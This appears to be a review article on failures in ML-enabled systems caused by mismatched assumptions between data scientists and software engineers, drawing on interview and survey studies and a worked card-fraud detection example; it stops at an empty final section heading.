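# Mismatch between data scientists and software engineers as a source of failure in ML-enabled systems: what the empirical literature reports

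## Who builds an ML-enabled system and what they hand to each other

An ML-enabled system is a software system in which at least one component is a machine learning (ML) model, meaning a model that a computer has learned from data. The model can be a small or large part of the system. *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (Nahar, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) contrasts tax software that has a small added feature for predicting audits with a system that is little more than a sales forecast and the code to email it every day. In either case, the model is often produced by different people, with different training, from those who build and run the software around it.

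Since about 2019, researchers have interviewed and surveyed data scientists and software engineers, studied their code and reviewed outage records. A recurring complaint is that a model did well when its makers tested it but then did not fit the software, data or machines in the finished product. Much of the literature traces this to wrong assumptions that one group makes about the other's work. Researchers disagree about how much of the trouble these assumptions cause.

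The usual account of the division of labour comes from *Component Mismatches Are a Critical Bottleneck to Fielding AI-Enabled Systems* (Lewis, Bellomo and Galyardt, 2019), written at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. A data scientist prepares data, then trains and evaluates the model. A software engineer builds the surrounding software and integrates the model into it. Operations staff deploy, run and monitor the result. The paper describes "three different and often completely separate workflows and people". Each name refers to a kind of work, whatever the person's job title, and one person may do more than one kind.

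### A fraud detector, from request to daily operation

Suppose a payment service handles card payments for shops, and its product manager wants it to catch more payments made with stolen cards. According to the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system*, a typical system has five layers: security checks at the terminal (the PIN, the balance), hand-written rules that block a payment outright, hand-written rules that score it for risk, a trained model that also scores it, and human investigators who review the alerts. The terminal checks and blocking rules work within milliseconds, before the payment goes through. The model works just afterwards, soon enough to block the card before the thief uses it again. The product manager is therefore asking for one new component in an existing system. It must score every payment quickly and raise no more alerts in a day than the investigators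 can check.

A data scientist begins with the service's records of past payments, each of which needs a label, "fraudulent" or "genuine". Investigators provide the labels by phoning cardholders about suspicious payments and recording the answers. The data scientist then throws out damaged records, fills gaps, and computes extra columns, known as features, that put a payment in context, such as the card's average spending, the number of payments that day, and the place of the previous purchase. This work produces a dataset and the code that prepared it, which is easy to overlook but matters later.

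The data scientist then trains a model, which is a function that takes a payment and returns a number. A programmer would normally write a function line by line, but here the data scientist chooses only its general form, and a learning algorithm fills in the details from the labelled examples. *Machine Learning in a Nutshell for Software Engineers*, a textbook chapter, gives a fraud model small enough to read, with two nested if-then-else conditions, one on the riskiness of the terminal and one on the amount of the payment. The data scientist allowed at most two levels of conditions, and the algorithm found the cut-off values. The chapter compares the algorithm to a compiler, because it produces a function from data much as a compiler produces one a computer can run from source code. Neither is needed once the product is running. A practical model may have hundreds or millions of learned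 values instead of two, and no investigator can correct it by editing a line.

Data scientists usually do all this in a notebook, a document made of short pieces of code that they can run one at a time and in any order while they try out variants. When a variant looks good, they save it as a model file, which holds the learned values. Other software has to load this file before the model can score anything.

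#### What a test score means

Before training, the data scientist splits the labelled payments into three parts: training data for the algorithm to learn from, validation data for choosing between variants, and test data held back until the end. This guards against a model that has in effect memorised its examples and does badly on new ones.

Suppose the test data holds 100,000 payments, of which 200 are fraudulent. The model raises 250 alerts, and 150 of them are right, a precision of 60%. It has found 150 of the 200 frauds, a recall of 75%. Its accuracy, the share of all payments it classified correctly, is 99.85%, but a model that called every payment genuine would reach 99.8%. Carnegie Mellon's course slides, Machine Learning in Production's *Model Correctness and Accuracy*, make the same point with a disease that affects one person in 2,000. A predictor that never reports the disease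 is right about 9,995 people in 10,000 and finds no patients. Fraud is rare enough for this to matter. The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank put it at around 0.002% of the value, rather than the number, of payments in the European Economic Area in 2024 (EBA, 2025).

A software engineer's test of a sales-tax calculation either passes or fails, whereas a model's score is a proportion that everyone involved expects to fall short of 100%. Whether 75% recall is good enough for the payment service depends on how much a missed fraud costs, how annoyed honest customers get when their cards stop working, and how many alerts the investigators can handle, so it can't be determined from the test data. According to the handbook, investigators may start to ignore alerts when too many are false, so a model with higher recall and lower precision could leave the service worse off.

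#### The handover and after

The data scientists then give the model to the software engineers. *Characterizing and Detecting Mismatch in Machine-Learning-Enabled Systems* (Lewis, Bellomo and Ozkaya, 2021) calls the model the main "hand off" between the two teams. The handover may include only the model file. A fuller one also includes the data-preparation code, the test results, sample inputs with acceptable outputs, a list of the libraries and hardware the model needs, and a note on what the score means.

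People in different roles disagree slightly about which of these matters most. Lewis and colleagues surveyed 31 practitioners, and all 16 data scientists rated evaluation metrics important or very important to share, compared with 8 of the 10 software engineers. All 10 engineers gave test cases and test data that rating, compared with 14 of the data scientists. All five respondents in operations or management rated system configuration that highly, as did 12 data scientists and 7 engineers. The groups are small and nearly everyone rated nearly everything important, so these are differences of degree.

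The software engineer now gives the model an interface, which defines how other components call it. The payment service will send a card number, an amount and a shop, and get back a score between 0 and 1. The model also needs the features it learned from, such as average spending. The data scientist computed these in a notebook from a finished table of old payments, but the engineer has to compute them from live data in a fraction of a second. If the two calculations differ, for example because one averages over the last 30 days and the other over the last 30 payments, the result is training-serving skew, a difference between training and use that makes the model perform worse than it did in testing. The engineer also decides what the system does with a score of 0.9, and what it does when no score arrives. Testing is repeated until every test passes, and then the complete system goes to operations.

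Operations staff install it on the service's machines and monitor it, along with the databases and data streams that feed it. The data they collect from the running system, called telemetry, readily shows response times, error messages and the number of alerts, but not whether the alerts are right. The system scores a payment in less than a second, but confirming a fraud means reaching the cardholder, which can take days or weeks, according to the *Introduction* of the Fraud Detection Handbook. Meanwhile the payments change, which data scientists call data drift. This is partly because criminals change their methods. The EBA reports a rise in frauds that trick the rightful cardholder into approving the payment, and a model trained on stolen cards had few examples of these in its training data. Eventually somebody has to send the investigators' new labels back to the data scientist, who retrains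 the model, and the sequence repeats. Because the model, the data and the software change on different schedules, parts that once worked together may stop doing so.

### Training and job titles

Nahar and colleagues describe how data scientists and software engineers are trained differently. Data science courses focus on statistics, learning algorithms and training models, typically on a fixed dataset that the teacher supplies, and students do not deploy the model or build a system around it. Software engineering courses cover designing, building and deploying systems with limited budgets and incomplete information, which requires trade-offs between the qualities of a system. Earlier research they cite found that software engineers who build models without further education often do so naively, and that data scientists prefer modelling but often end up doing engineering work.

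Software engineering degrees have been slow to close the gap between engineers and data scientists. In *Teaching Machine Learning to Software Engineers*, Kahani and Jaskolka (2026) compared the required courses of five undergraduate programmes on four continents with a list of topics that engineers of ML-based systems need. The courses covered programming, databases and operating systems extensively, but only one programme required a course called Artificial Intelligence. The instructors they surveyed wanted students to learn to track model versions and monitor models in use, which few of the programmes covered. Five programmes are a small sample, though they were chosen to represent different kinds of institution.

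Job titles are a poor guide to who does what, because they differ in emphasis but overlap heavily. Cao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Job Titles*, analysed 36,081 early-career job advertisements from LinkedIn with a tool that detects recurring themes in text. Developing machine learning models appeared in the task descriptions of 79.2% of advertisements for data scientists and 71.0% of those for machine learning engineers, a newer title for people who specialise in getting models into working applications. Software development was most common in advertisements for software engineers, at 61.5%. Nearly all of the advertisements were for internships, and the tool sometimes reacts to incidental wording, so the percentages are better evidence of the overlap than of any exact division of work.

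Inside companies, the roles overlap more. *The AI Roles Continuum* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which a scientist develops a model in a notebook and a machine learning engineer rewrites it as robust code, but it also describes engineers who tune models and scientists who deploy their own. In *Exploring CoCo Challenges in ML Engineering Teams* (2026), a participant from the semiconductor industry reported that data scientists did everything from data extraction to model development because most teams had no specialist data engineers or machine learning engineers.

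Where the handover happens depends on who builds the system. Nahar and colleagues interviewed 45 practitioners in 28 organisations. In one eight-person team with a single, somewhat isolated data scientist, the model passes between colleagues. In another organisation, an outside company trains and runs the model and gives its client an interface to call instead of a model file. The order of work also differs. Thirteen organisations built a model first and a product around it later, thirteen added a model to an existing or planned product, and two developed both in parallel. The fraud detector above belongs to the second group.

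### Four ways for the parts not to fit

Lewis, Bellomo and Ozkaya open their 2021 study with four examples of what can go wrong, and each has a counterpart in the payment service.

- The machines in use have less computing power than the model needs. The data scientist trained and tested a large model on a powerful computer, and on the service's ordinary servers each score takes three seconds.
- The training data differ from the operational data, the data the system receives in use. The model learned from payments in physical shops, and the service has since moved mostly to online ones.
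- The model's inputs and outputs do not match the data types of the surrounding software. The model works on amounts in euros, the payment system sends whole cents and a currency code, and an engineer writes page after page of "glue code" to translate.
- The monitoring tools do not track the measure by which the data scientist judged the model. Every light on the operations dashboard is green, and recall has fallen from 75% to 40%.

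In all four cases, each person's own part may work as its maker intended. The fault comes from a wrong assumption that one person made about a part someone else built. Lewis and colleagues call this an ML mismatch when sharing information would have prevented it. The 2019 paper had listed the same four examples and a fifth, in which a system fails because its developers could not repeat the tests from the model's training.

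### Five explanations

Researchers and practitioners account for such failures in five main ways.

1. One role had information that another needed, such as the hardware the model would run on, and did not pass it on.
2. The two professions use different words and judge work by different standards, so they misread even the information they do share.
3. Team boundaries and unclear responsibilities leave nobody with both the duty and the power to make the parts fit.
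4. A trained model resists the kind of interface that lets engineers divide up work, because nobody can state exactly what it should return for every input.
5. Most outages of ML-enabled systems are ordinary software failures, and would happen whatever the data scientists and engineers told each other.

These explanations differ in emphasis more than they contradict each other, though the fifth fits less well with the rest. Many authors hold several at once. Grace Lewis, for example, co-wrote both the 2021 mismatch study, the main source for the missing-information explanation, and the interview study with Nahar, a leading source for the team-boundary explanation.

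## First view: failures come from information that one role did not give another

The simplest explanation for a model that does not fit its system is that one person knew something another person needed and did not pass it on. The fullest case for this view comes from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute (SEI), which the US Department of Defense funds. It began with a 2019 position paper that contained a study plan but no data. Lewis and colleagues wrote about government systems, where they expected data scientists, software engineers and operations staff to work for three different organisations. They argued that people from different disciplines make assumptions they do not state. They proposed to collect examples of mismatch, identify the missing fact behind each one, and record such facts in descriptors, which are machine-readable files that people and tools could check.

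In the slides for the conference talk, Lewis and colleagues gave an invented example. A system needs a model with an accuracy of at least 90%. The data scientist delivers one with 92%, so the software engineer accepts and integrates it. The model then scores 65% on the engineer's own test data. The engineer finds that the test data and the training data are distributed differently, which could explain the drop.

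The 92% was correct for one mix of inputs, but the engineer did not know which. To see how much the mix matters, suppose a model reads scanned forms and gets 95% of typed forms right but only 55% of handwritten ones. If 92.5% of the data scientist's forms are typed, the accuracy is 0.925 × 95 + 0.075 × 55 = 92%. In an office where only a quarter of the forms are typed, the same model's accuracy is 0.25 × 95 + 0.75 × 55 = 65%. A note at the handover that nearly all the test forms were typed would have warned the engineer.

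The slides also suggest why nobody asks for the note. Data scientists focus on how confident they can be in the model's results. Software engineers usually have some idea of what data the system will receive, but may not ask the questions a data scientist would ask about it. Operations staff watch for crashes and bugs more than for gradual statistical change.

### What counts as an ML mismatch

In their 2021 study, Lewis and colleagues define an ML mismatch as a problem that arises from a wrong assumption about an element of the system and has a negative consequence. They add that the problem can be traced to information that would have prevented it if shared.

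It is unclear how much weight the three researchers put on that addition. Their paper states it plainly after the definition, but one of them, Ozkaya (2021), wrote in *What is Really Different in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems?* that they "posit" it. The page for CMU SEI's *TEC*, a later tool for recording this kind of information, gives the definition without the addition.

If an ML mismatch is defined as preventable through better communication, then better communication would have prevented every mismatch by definition. Treating preventability as a hypothesis instead requires looking for wrong assumptions that better communication would not have corrected. Because of how they selected their cases, Lewis and colleagues did not look for such assumptions.

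Software engineers had described a similar problem long before, in a system without machine learning. In *Architectural Mismatch*, Garlan, Allen and Ockerbloom (1995) describe building Aesop, a generator of software design tools, from four existing packages: a database, a user interface toolkit, a way for tools to notify each other of events, and a way for one program to call procedures in another. They expected the work to take six months and one person-year, but it took two years and nearly five person-years. Their first attempt to save a simple diagram of about 20 objects took several minutes. They attributed virtually all of the trouble to conflicting assumptions built into the packages, such as which one controlled the order in which things ran.

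The resemblance is close, and both ideas come from Carnegie Mellon, but neither of the SEI papers cites the earlier work. The ideas also differ in that Garlan's team described assumptions built into software, while the SEI researchers describe assumptions held by people. In a retrospective that reuses the title *Architectural Mismatch*, Garlan, Allen and Ockerbloom (2009) point out that they had the source code of the packages and knew the programming languages. In one sense they had all the information, but they lacked a statement of the assumptions built into each package.

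The same can happen when a data scientist hands a complete notebook to a software engineer. The notebook may include the line of code that averages a card's spending over 30 days, and the engineer may still assume it averages over 30 payments. So the SEI's explanation works only if "sharing" means stating assumptions, which requires somebody to notice that they are making one.

### How the researchers collected their cases

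Between November 2019 and July 2020, Lewis and colleagues interviewed 20 practitioners for an hour each. They chose contacts from their current and past collaborations who had developed or deployed operational ML-enabled systems. They excluded people who had only built models in academic work or standalone models that produced reports. Before the interview, each person received slides describing the study. The interviewers asked for examples of mismatch, the consequences, and the information that the interviewee believed would have avoided the problem.

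The researchers cut the transcripts into segments, one for each example. Two of them judged every segment independently, and a third resolved disagreements in discussion with them. A segment had to meet two conditions:

- Somebody had made an incorrect assumption about an element of the system. A software engineer might have assumed, for example, that the model could take operational data as it came.
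- The situation would not have occurred if the people involved had shared information. In that example, the data scientists could have delivered their data-preparation code along with the model.

They rejected problems that lay inside one role's own work, such as a data scientist's poor choice of model parameters, engineers using different versions of Python, or a monitoring tool with bad alerts. They also rejected problems that sharing information could not solve, such as a data science team without enough data to train the model.

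Two researchers then labeled each mismatch with up to three system elements that the uncommunicated information was about. A third researcher consolidated the labels, and they agreed after three rounds. The initial labels came from the list of system elements in the slides that the interviewees had received, though the researchers added others as they went. Interviewees who had just read that list may well have searched their memories element by element, so the categories are partly the researchers' own.

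The interviews produced 140 mismatches and 232 pieces of missing information, in seven categories and 34 subcategories. To check the categories, the researchers sent a survey to the interviewees and asked them to pass it on to qualified colleagues. They received 31 responses, 15 from interviewees. Respondents rated the importance of sharing each of the 34 kinds of information.

### What was missing

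| What the information was about | Share of the 232 pieces | Most common gap, with its share of the category |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 36% | Test cases and test data (17%), tied with specifications and interfaces (17%) |
| Operational environment | 16% | Telemetry, such as logs, runtime measurements and user feedback (54%) |
| Task and purpose | 15% | The business goal that the model should serve (29%) |
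| Raw data | 10% | How, when and where the data originated (48%) |
| Development environment | 9% | Programming languages, tools and libraries (45%) |
| Operational data | 8% | Statistics for judging whether the training data is suitable (37%) |
| Training data | 6% | The steps that turned raw data into training data (62%) |

The trained model is the main thing data scientists hand to engineers. One engineer could never get the data scientists to say what components existed, what their specifications were, or what test would reproduce their results.

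The most common gap, though, was telemetry, with 20 examples against 14 for test cases. A data scientist described a typical case in which the running system makes a bad prediction and somebody asks the data scientist to investigate. They cannot reproduce the event without the input data that the system received at that moment. Here the missing information had to go the other way, from operations to the person who trained the model.

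Most of the remaining cases also concern information a data scientist needed. One data scientist said that tasks often arrive as a large amount of data and a request to "do some data science to it", which leaves the data scientist to decide what the problem is. Another explained that when raw data has no documentation, you cannot tell whether a value is normal, whether you may remove outliers, or what some of the categories mean.

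A member of operations staff gave an example involving operational data. The prototype received its data through a long, complicated pipeline, but the deployed system was to take it straight from a sensor. Somebody then had to rebuild the pipeline on the device, with many opportunities for error.

Information about the development environment is the software engineer's part of the handover. One engineer converted models from R and found that it handles decimal fractions slightly differently from Python. The conversion was almost like optimising the whole model again. On training data, an engineer complained that the group designing the ML pipeline had also chosen the features, which locked in the design and kept others from exploring different kinds of model.

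Data scientists would normally hold the information about the trained model and the training data, and these categories make up 42% of the total. The other 58% concerns things that managers, data owners, software engineers or operations staff are more likely to know. The common complaint that data scientists hand over a bare model file therefore covers less than half of the collection. This split is rough because several people may know the same fact. Most interviewees were also data scientists, who are well placed to notice what others failed to tell them. To reduce this bias, the researchers asked everyone about information they had not provided as well as information they had not received.

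### Why a test set is not a test case

Fourteen examples concern test cases. Some of the engineers had received test data, but according to Lewis and colleagues, that data was often itself the cause of a mismatch. Data scientists test constantly, but software engineers need different things from a test.

The data scientist tests the fraud detector by measuring two proportions, precision and recall. A software engineer's test typically consists of one input and its expected output. So the engineer sends the newly installed model a payment labelled "fraudulent" and gets a score of 0.31, which is too low to raise an alert.

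The engineer cannot easily tell whether this test has failed. The model misses a quarter of the frauds in the test set, and this may be one of them, or the engineer may have sent the amount in cents to a model that expects euros. To tell which, the engineer needs the score that the same payment received on the data scientist's computer, because the label "fraudulent" is the same in both cases. If that score was also 0.31, allowing for rounding, the installation is probably sound. This check requires the model's earlier outputs and a tolerance, which a labelled test set does not include.

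Lewis and colleagues argue that because a model's output is uncertain, a test should state acceptable boundaries or an expected order of results instead of exact values. For example, a test might check that a first purchase in a foreign country at four in the morning scores higher than the weekly groceries.

They also found that the test data left out error cases, such as faulty inputs and inputs unlike anything in the training data. In the fraud detector example, the data scientist threw out damaged records before splitting the data, so no payment in the test set lacks an amount or has an unknown currency code. The live system will receive such payments, and the engineer has to decide how to handle them.

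A model can also be accurate enough but still unusable, like the one mentioned in *MLTEing Models* (Maffey, Cruickshank and colleagues, 2023) that takes unacceptably long to produce a result.

Brower-Sinning, Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *Using Quality Attribute Scenarios for ML Model Test Case Generation*, show what a fuller set of test cases could look like. Their example is an imaginary app that identifies flowers for visitors to a botanical garden. Each test case specifies the data, a measurement with a condition for passing, and the circumstances. Three of the five require new or rearranged data:

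- The model must reach 90% accuracy in every section of the garden, so the tester has to group the photos by section.
- It must do as well on blurred photos as on sharp ones, so the tester has to blur some, at three strengths.
- It must do as well when the camera loses one of its three colour channels, so the tester has to remove each channel in turn.

Whether the second and third pass depends on a statistical test for a difference between the two sets of photos. With few photos, the test can easily miss a real drop.

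The data scientist's original test photos are enough for the remaining two. One of these requires the model to run on the cheap devices that the garden lends to visitors, using at most 512 MB of memory and 30% of the processor. The data scientist did not know the memory limit, and someone who knew the devices had to supply it.

Lewis (2024), in *Integrated T&E of ML Capabilities to Improve Mission-Readiness of ML Models*, lists causes of the shortage of test cases on both sides of the handover. Model developers lack requirements to test against, knowledge of the system around the model, and representative test data. The people who integrate the model have no data or documentation and do not know how to test an ML model. A colleague could have supplied most of what was missing, but not knowing how to test a model is a gap in skill. A test file from the data scientist would help only an engineer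 who knew how to use it.

SEI researchers have described the size of the problem differently. Ozkaya said test cases and data accounted for "the majority of the observed challenges", while Lewis called their absence one of the largest sources of mismatch. The 14 examples of this problem make up 10% of the 140 mismatches, which fits Lewis's description but not Ozkaya's.

### What the counts can support

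Lewis and colleagues counted a problem as a mismatch only if shared information would have solved it, so their 140 mismatches do not show what share of all failures in ML-enabled systems comes from unshared information. The paper gives no count of the segments that the researchers rejected, which would have helped in estimating that share.

The percentages are shares of the missing information collected, so the 36% for the trained model is not the share of projects affected or of the damage done. A mismatch that wasted an afternoon counts as much as one that ended a project.

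Whether information would have prevented a problem is also a judgement, made afterwards from one person's account. It is easy in the flower example, because a smaller model would have been the obvious choice if the data scientist had known the memory limit. Two of the interview cases are harder. The manager who asks for "some data science" may have no goal to pass on. The engineer who complained about the pipeline group was objecting to another group's decision. It is hard to name a document that would have changed that decision, and a researcher with a different question might have classified the case as one of unclear responsibilities.

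#### Role differences

Lewis and colleagues also argue, based on the survey, that data scientists and software engineers prioritize different information and that this may contribute to the mismatches. For example, all 16 data scientists rated evaluation metrics highly, but only 8 of the 10 engineers did.

If the roles made no difference, this split would arise by chance about one time in seven. Two of the 26 people did not give the item a high rating. There are 26 × 25 / 2 = 325 ways to choose two people from 26, and in 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 of them both are engineers, so the probability is 45/325, or about 0.14.

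Test cases again had two dissenters, both data scientists. If two dissenters were drawn at random from the 26 respondents, both would be data scientists in 120 of the 325 possible pairs, or 37% of the time. The widest gap in the survey was over the rate at which operational data arrives, which all 10 engineers but only 11 of the 16 data scientists thought important to share. The chance that five randomly drawn dissenters would all be data scientists is 4,368/65,780, or about 0.07, so one gap of that size among 34 items is unremarkable.

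The calculation also treats the 26 answers as independent, but some respondents were colleagues who had received the survey from one another. The roles may still differ, since a survey this small could easily have missed a real difference of moderate size. The explanation for the gaps is plausible, but the survey adds little evidence for it.

#### Where the interviews and the survey disagree

Interviewees gave more examples of mismatch involving telemetry than anything else, yet telemetry received the most "not important" ratings of the survey items on the operational environment. Lewis and colleagues attribute these ratings to the small number of operations staff who answered the survey. Many interviewees could not name anyone in operations on their team.

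The ratings by role do not favour that explanation. Nine of the 10 engineers and 13 of the 16 data scientists considered telemetry important to share, but only 3 of the 5 respondents in operations or management did. If those five were typical, a survey with more people like them would have produced a lower rating, but five people, some of them managers, are too few to settle this. Another possibility is that operations staff already have the telemetry, while data scientists miss it when they cannot reproduce a bad prediction. That would fit the SEI's view well, since people are unlikely to send information if they do not know that anyone is missing it.

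The format and meaning of operational data show the opposite pattern. All 31 respondents rated this information important, but the interviews produced only three examples of problems with it. Lewis and colleagues suggest that in many systems the raw data comes from the operational data, so the data scientist already has this information. Another possible explanation is that people reliably share information that everyone agrees is important.

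Survey respondents rated how important each item was to share, but not how often people failed to share it. This weakens the survey as a check on the interviews, though the researchers take the high ratings as evidence that they identified valid causes of mismatch. Respondents could rate an item as very important without ever having seen a project suffer for lack of it, and nearly half of them had supplied the original examples.

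Programming languages and tools are a third case, with 19 examples across two categories, ten for the trained model and nine for the development environment, but comparatively low ratings. Lewis and colleagues think that conversion between languages was common mostly among interviewees from government, where outside contractors develop the models. They also note a trend towards running the model as a separate small service that other software calls over a network, which hides the language from the caller. If they are right, a study of companies that build their own models would find fewer of these problems, and its proportions would differ from those in the table.

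The lowest-rated item was the version of the training data, which only 19 of the 31 respondents thought important to share. This surprised Lewis and colleagues, because anyone retraining a model or investigating why it misbehaves would seem to need to know exactly which data it learned from. Perhaps few of the respondents had ever had to do either.

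## Second view: the two professions use different words and standards

Researchers who have interviewed data scientists and software engineers describe cases where the sender and the receiver of a fact understood it differently, even on teams whose members get on well and talk often. The missing-information explanation doesn't account for these cases because it relies on both people understanding the fact the same way.

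The two explanations overlap. A misread requirement is also a wrong assumption that clearer wording might have prevented, so Lewis and colleagues could have counted many such cases as ML mismatches. But the two explanations call for different remedies. Sending the data scientist's test report would help an engineer who never received it, but not one who read "good performance" in it and expected a fast model.

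### Two meanings of "performance"

*Theory and Practice of Algorithm Engineering* (2021) distinguishes between two things researchers measure as "performance", how an algorithm computes and how good its output is. They typically count correct and incorrect answers for a program that analyses sentences, but may care mainly about running time for one that searches text. Data scientists usually use the word to mean output quality, while software engineers usually mean speed or use of computing power.

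Suppose the payment service's product manager asks for better performance from the fraud detector because investigators have complained that alerts arrive late. The data scientist takes this to mean a more accurate model and trains a larger one. On the test data, both models raise 250 alerts, but the larger one catches 160 of the 200 frauds instead of 150, so recall rises from 75% to 80% and precision from 60% to 64%. However, each score now takes 200 milliseconds to compute instead of 50.

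One server scores the payments one at a time, and 15 arrive every second at the evening peak. The old model could score 20 a second, but the new one scores only 5, so the queue grows by 10 every second. After ten minutes, 6,000 payments are waiting, and the last of them will get its score 20 minutes later. Because a thief can keep spending during that delay, the service may well stop fewer frauds than before, even though the new model recognises more of them.

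The engineer could also mishandle the request. The engineer finds that looking up each card's recent payments takes most of the time, and replaces the lookup with a nightly summary. Scores now take 10 milliseconds. But one of the model's features is the number of payments that day, which the nightly summary cannot contain. Recall falls, and the engineer's speed measurements will not show it.

In both cases, the person who did the work could truthfully report better performance. Microsoft's *Beyond the metrics* (2022), a blog post about designing models with users in mind, warns against the data scientist's version of this error, since more accuracy does not help users while a model is too slow.

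Saying "latency" (delay) instead of "performance" only partly solves the problem. *Voice Agents* (2026), a paper on AI systems that people talk to, lists several intervals called latency, such as the time until the first sound of a reply and the time from microphone input to an action. The larger fraud model has a latency of 200 milliseconds measured from when it begins work on a payment, and 20 minutes measured from when the payment arrives. A requirement that both professions would read the same way might be at least 75% recall, with at most 250 alerts per 100,000 payments and 99% of scores ready within half a second of the payment's arrival.

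Setting requirements for both accuracy and latency takes knowledge from both professions. *Towards Effective Collaboration between Software Engineers and Data Scientists* (Busquim, Araújo and colleagues, 2024) reports on two focus groups with five data scientists and two software engineers. One data scientist described a business owner who asks for a certain accuracy and a certain latency. The data scientist knows how to reach the accuracy but may not know whether the available machines allow the latency, which an engineer can help determine. Another pointed out that "performance" can mean accuracy or computational performance, and that a very complex model is useless if no available machine can run it. This participant also claimed advanced software engineering skills, which may be why they made these points.

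In *On the Interaction between Software Engineers and Data Scientists*, Busquim, Villamizar and colleagues (2024) interviewed both data scientists and two of the six software engineers working on a system that proposes settlements for legal disputes in Rio de Janeiro. One data scientist recalled requirements such as "the model needs to be fast". The gap between what people wanted and what was possible led to many meetings. Nahar and colleagues found that model teams rarely receive requirements beyond accuracy and usually do not feel responsible for testing latency.

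### Explaining a model to people who did not build it

*How AI Developers Overcome Communication Challenges in a Multidisciplinary Team* (Piorkowski, Park and colleagues, 2021) gives the closest look at how data scientists deal with such gaps. The researchers held ten interview sessions with three data scientists and a strategy consultant in one IBM department, which built models for other teams to take over and maintain. In six of the sessions, the interviewees went through slides and documents they had made for those teams.

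The consultant spent two to three days on three slides explaining precision and recall. The audience understood the terms better but still could not connect them with their business. For the fraud detector, a useful explanation would be that it misses a quarter of fraudulent payments and that two in five of its alerts concern an honest customer.

Some clients were used to software that follows fixed rules, and they insisted that a single factor should always produce a match. When a round of work on the model brought no improvement, the consultant had to persuade them that nothing was broken. The department responded with informal teaching sessions, examples from the clients' own business, and a shared document of answers once the same questions had come up in two or three meetings. The clients also taught the data scientists what they meant by a "near match", and a data scientist had to show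 them how the code expressed it.

Piorkowski and colleagues call their findings preliminary. They interviewed four people from one company, all on the side that did the explaining. The study is also only modest evidence of a gap between data scientists and software engineers in particular, because the hard cases mostly involved business staff. Questions about code, such as what a certain line did, were easy to answer.

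*Exploring Collaboration and Communication Challenges in ML Engineering Teams* (Azamnouri, Haug and colleagues, 2026), the semiconductor study, summarises research by Almahmoud and colleagues (2021) on how people in different roles talk about model quality. Almahmoud's team interviewed 15 practitioners at a large international technology company and then surveyed 168 team members. For the participants, quality included legal compliance, ethics, operational readiness and user satisfaction as well as accuracy. Technical staff often reasoned from ML measures and probabilities, while product managers and user experience designers cared more about usability and trust. The summary separates technical staff from everyone else, which would put data scientists and software engineers in the same group.

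People who build models do not always put accuracy first. In *Industry Practitioners Perspectives on AI Model Quality* (2026), which drew on 15 interviews and a survey of 50 practitioners, interviewees ranked efficiency above correctness for real-time applications.

### Who is present at each step

People are more likely to understand a word differently if they haven't worked together. For *How do Data Science Workers Collaborate?*, Zhang, Muller and Wang (2020) surveyed IBM employees about who took part in each of six steps of a recent data science project, and received 183 responses between January and April 2019. Managers were strongly involved in the initial planning and the final evaluation and reporting, but largely absent while others prepared the data, designed the features and trained the model. Engineers, analysts and programmers were most active in those middle steps. Researchers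 and scientists took part throughout.

Respondents used few documents and almost no meetings or calls while designing features, the step in which a data scientist decides, for example, that "average spending" covers the last 30 days. Zhang and colleagues conclude that important decisions can end up in the data without anyone documenting them.

The survey cannot compare data scientists with software engineers directly, because its "engineer/analyst/programmer" category may include both. The respondents were volunteers from the company's data science chat channels, who may collaborate more than most.

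### Notebooks and maintained software

The professions also differ in what they consider good code. A data scientist exploring an idea wants an answer quickly and may soon throw the code away, while a software engineer wants code that someone unfamiliar with it can safely change later. In *It Comes in Notebooks*, Shome, Cruz and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners in Europe about turning exploratory code into maintainable code, and identified 23 kinds of change.

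Some of these changes tidy the code, for example by removing abandoned experiments or dividing a long script into functions. Many others automate checks that a person used to make. In a notebook, the data scientist runs a piece of code, sees that half a column in the resulting table is empty, and stops. When the same code runs automatically every night, nobody looks at the table, so somebody has to write a check that counts the missing values and decide what should happen when there are too many. One interviewee wrote tests that halt the whole process so that bad figures never reach a business report.

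Shome and colleagues call this postponed work "oversight debt", a form of technical debt (extra work that a shortcut creates for later). They consider it unavoidable with notebooks, however clean the code. They also argue that restructuring early makes sense only if the data scientist knows that the model will go into use, and many prototypes never do. By this reasoning, an untidy notebook can be a sensible choice. Some preparation may still help, since one interviewee who wrote notebook code in functions and classes from the start found the later conversion easier.

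All 13 interviewees, whatever their job title, wrote prototypes in notebooks and later moved the relevant code into scripts. Engineers also use notebooks when they experiment, so the difference in standards seems to depend at least partly on the stage of the work.

#### Versions

Software engineers commonly store code in a version control system such as Git, which records changes to each file. Seven of Shome's interviewees adopted Git, code review or automated releases when they stopped using notebooks. Machine learning projects need to record more than code, because the same code produces a different model when trained on different data. Interviewees used separate tools to log the settings and results of each training run.

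In the Rio project, the engineers gave the data scientists Git repositories, but the two teams never discussed how to use them. The training scripts ended up alongside the code that served the model, and every new release loaded large files it did not need. A data scientist may reasonably expect a repository to hold everything that produced the model, while an engineer may reasonably expect it to hold what the product needs to run.

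#### Documentation and testing

The figures on documentation in Zhang and colleagues' survey do not fit the usual picture of careless data scientists and careful engineers. The researchers grouped 76 respondents by the tools they mentioned. One group of 44 relied mainly on Python and the statistics package SPSS, and 80% of its members described themselves as engineers, analysts or programmers. Only 29% of this group wrote separate documents to explain their code, compared with 62% of the 13 people who worked mainly in notebooks and 63% of the 19 who relied on project tools such as GitHub and Slack. The groups are small, and a single person in the notebook group changes its figure by about eight points.

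People may also remember their habits as better than they were, so evidence from the code itself is valuable. Zhang and colleagues cite an analysis by Rule and colleagues of a million notebooks from GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Few of the people who wrote them had used the text cells meant for explanations. Because the analysis covered only notebooks, it cannot show whether software engineers explain their code any better.

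Both studies are from 2020 or earlier. Shome's interviewees, who spoke in late 2024 and early 2025, described moving explanations from notebooks into permanent documentation and using frameworks that force code into a standard structure. Two still kept two versions of the same file, a notebook for exploring and a script for the product, and found this frustrating. If the versions come to differ, they can cause training-serving skew.

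Standards for testing differ more deeply, as the confusion between test sets and test cases showed. The SEI is still concerned with this difference. Its *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (2026) lists properties to consider when testing a model, and is meant partly for data scientists unfamiliar with "quality attributes", the engineers' term for properties such as speed and reliability.

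### Delay or failure

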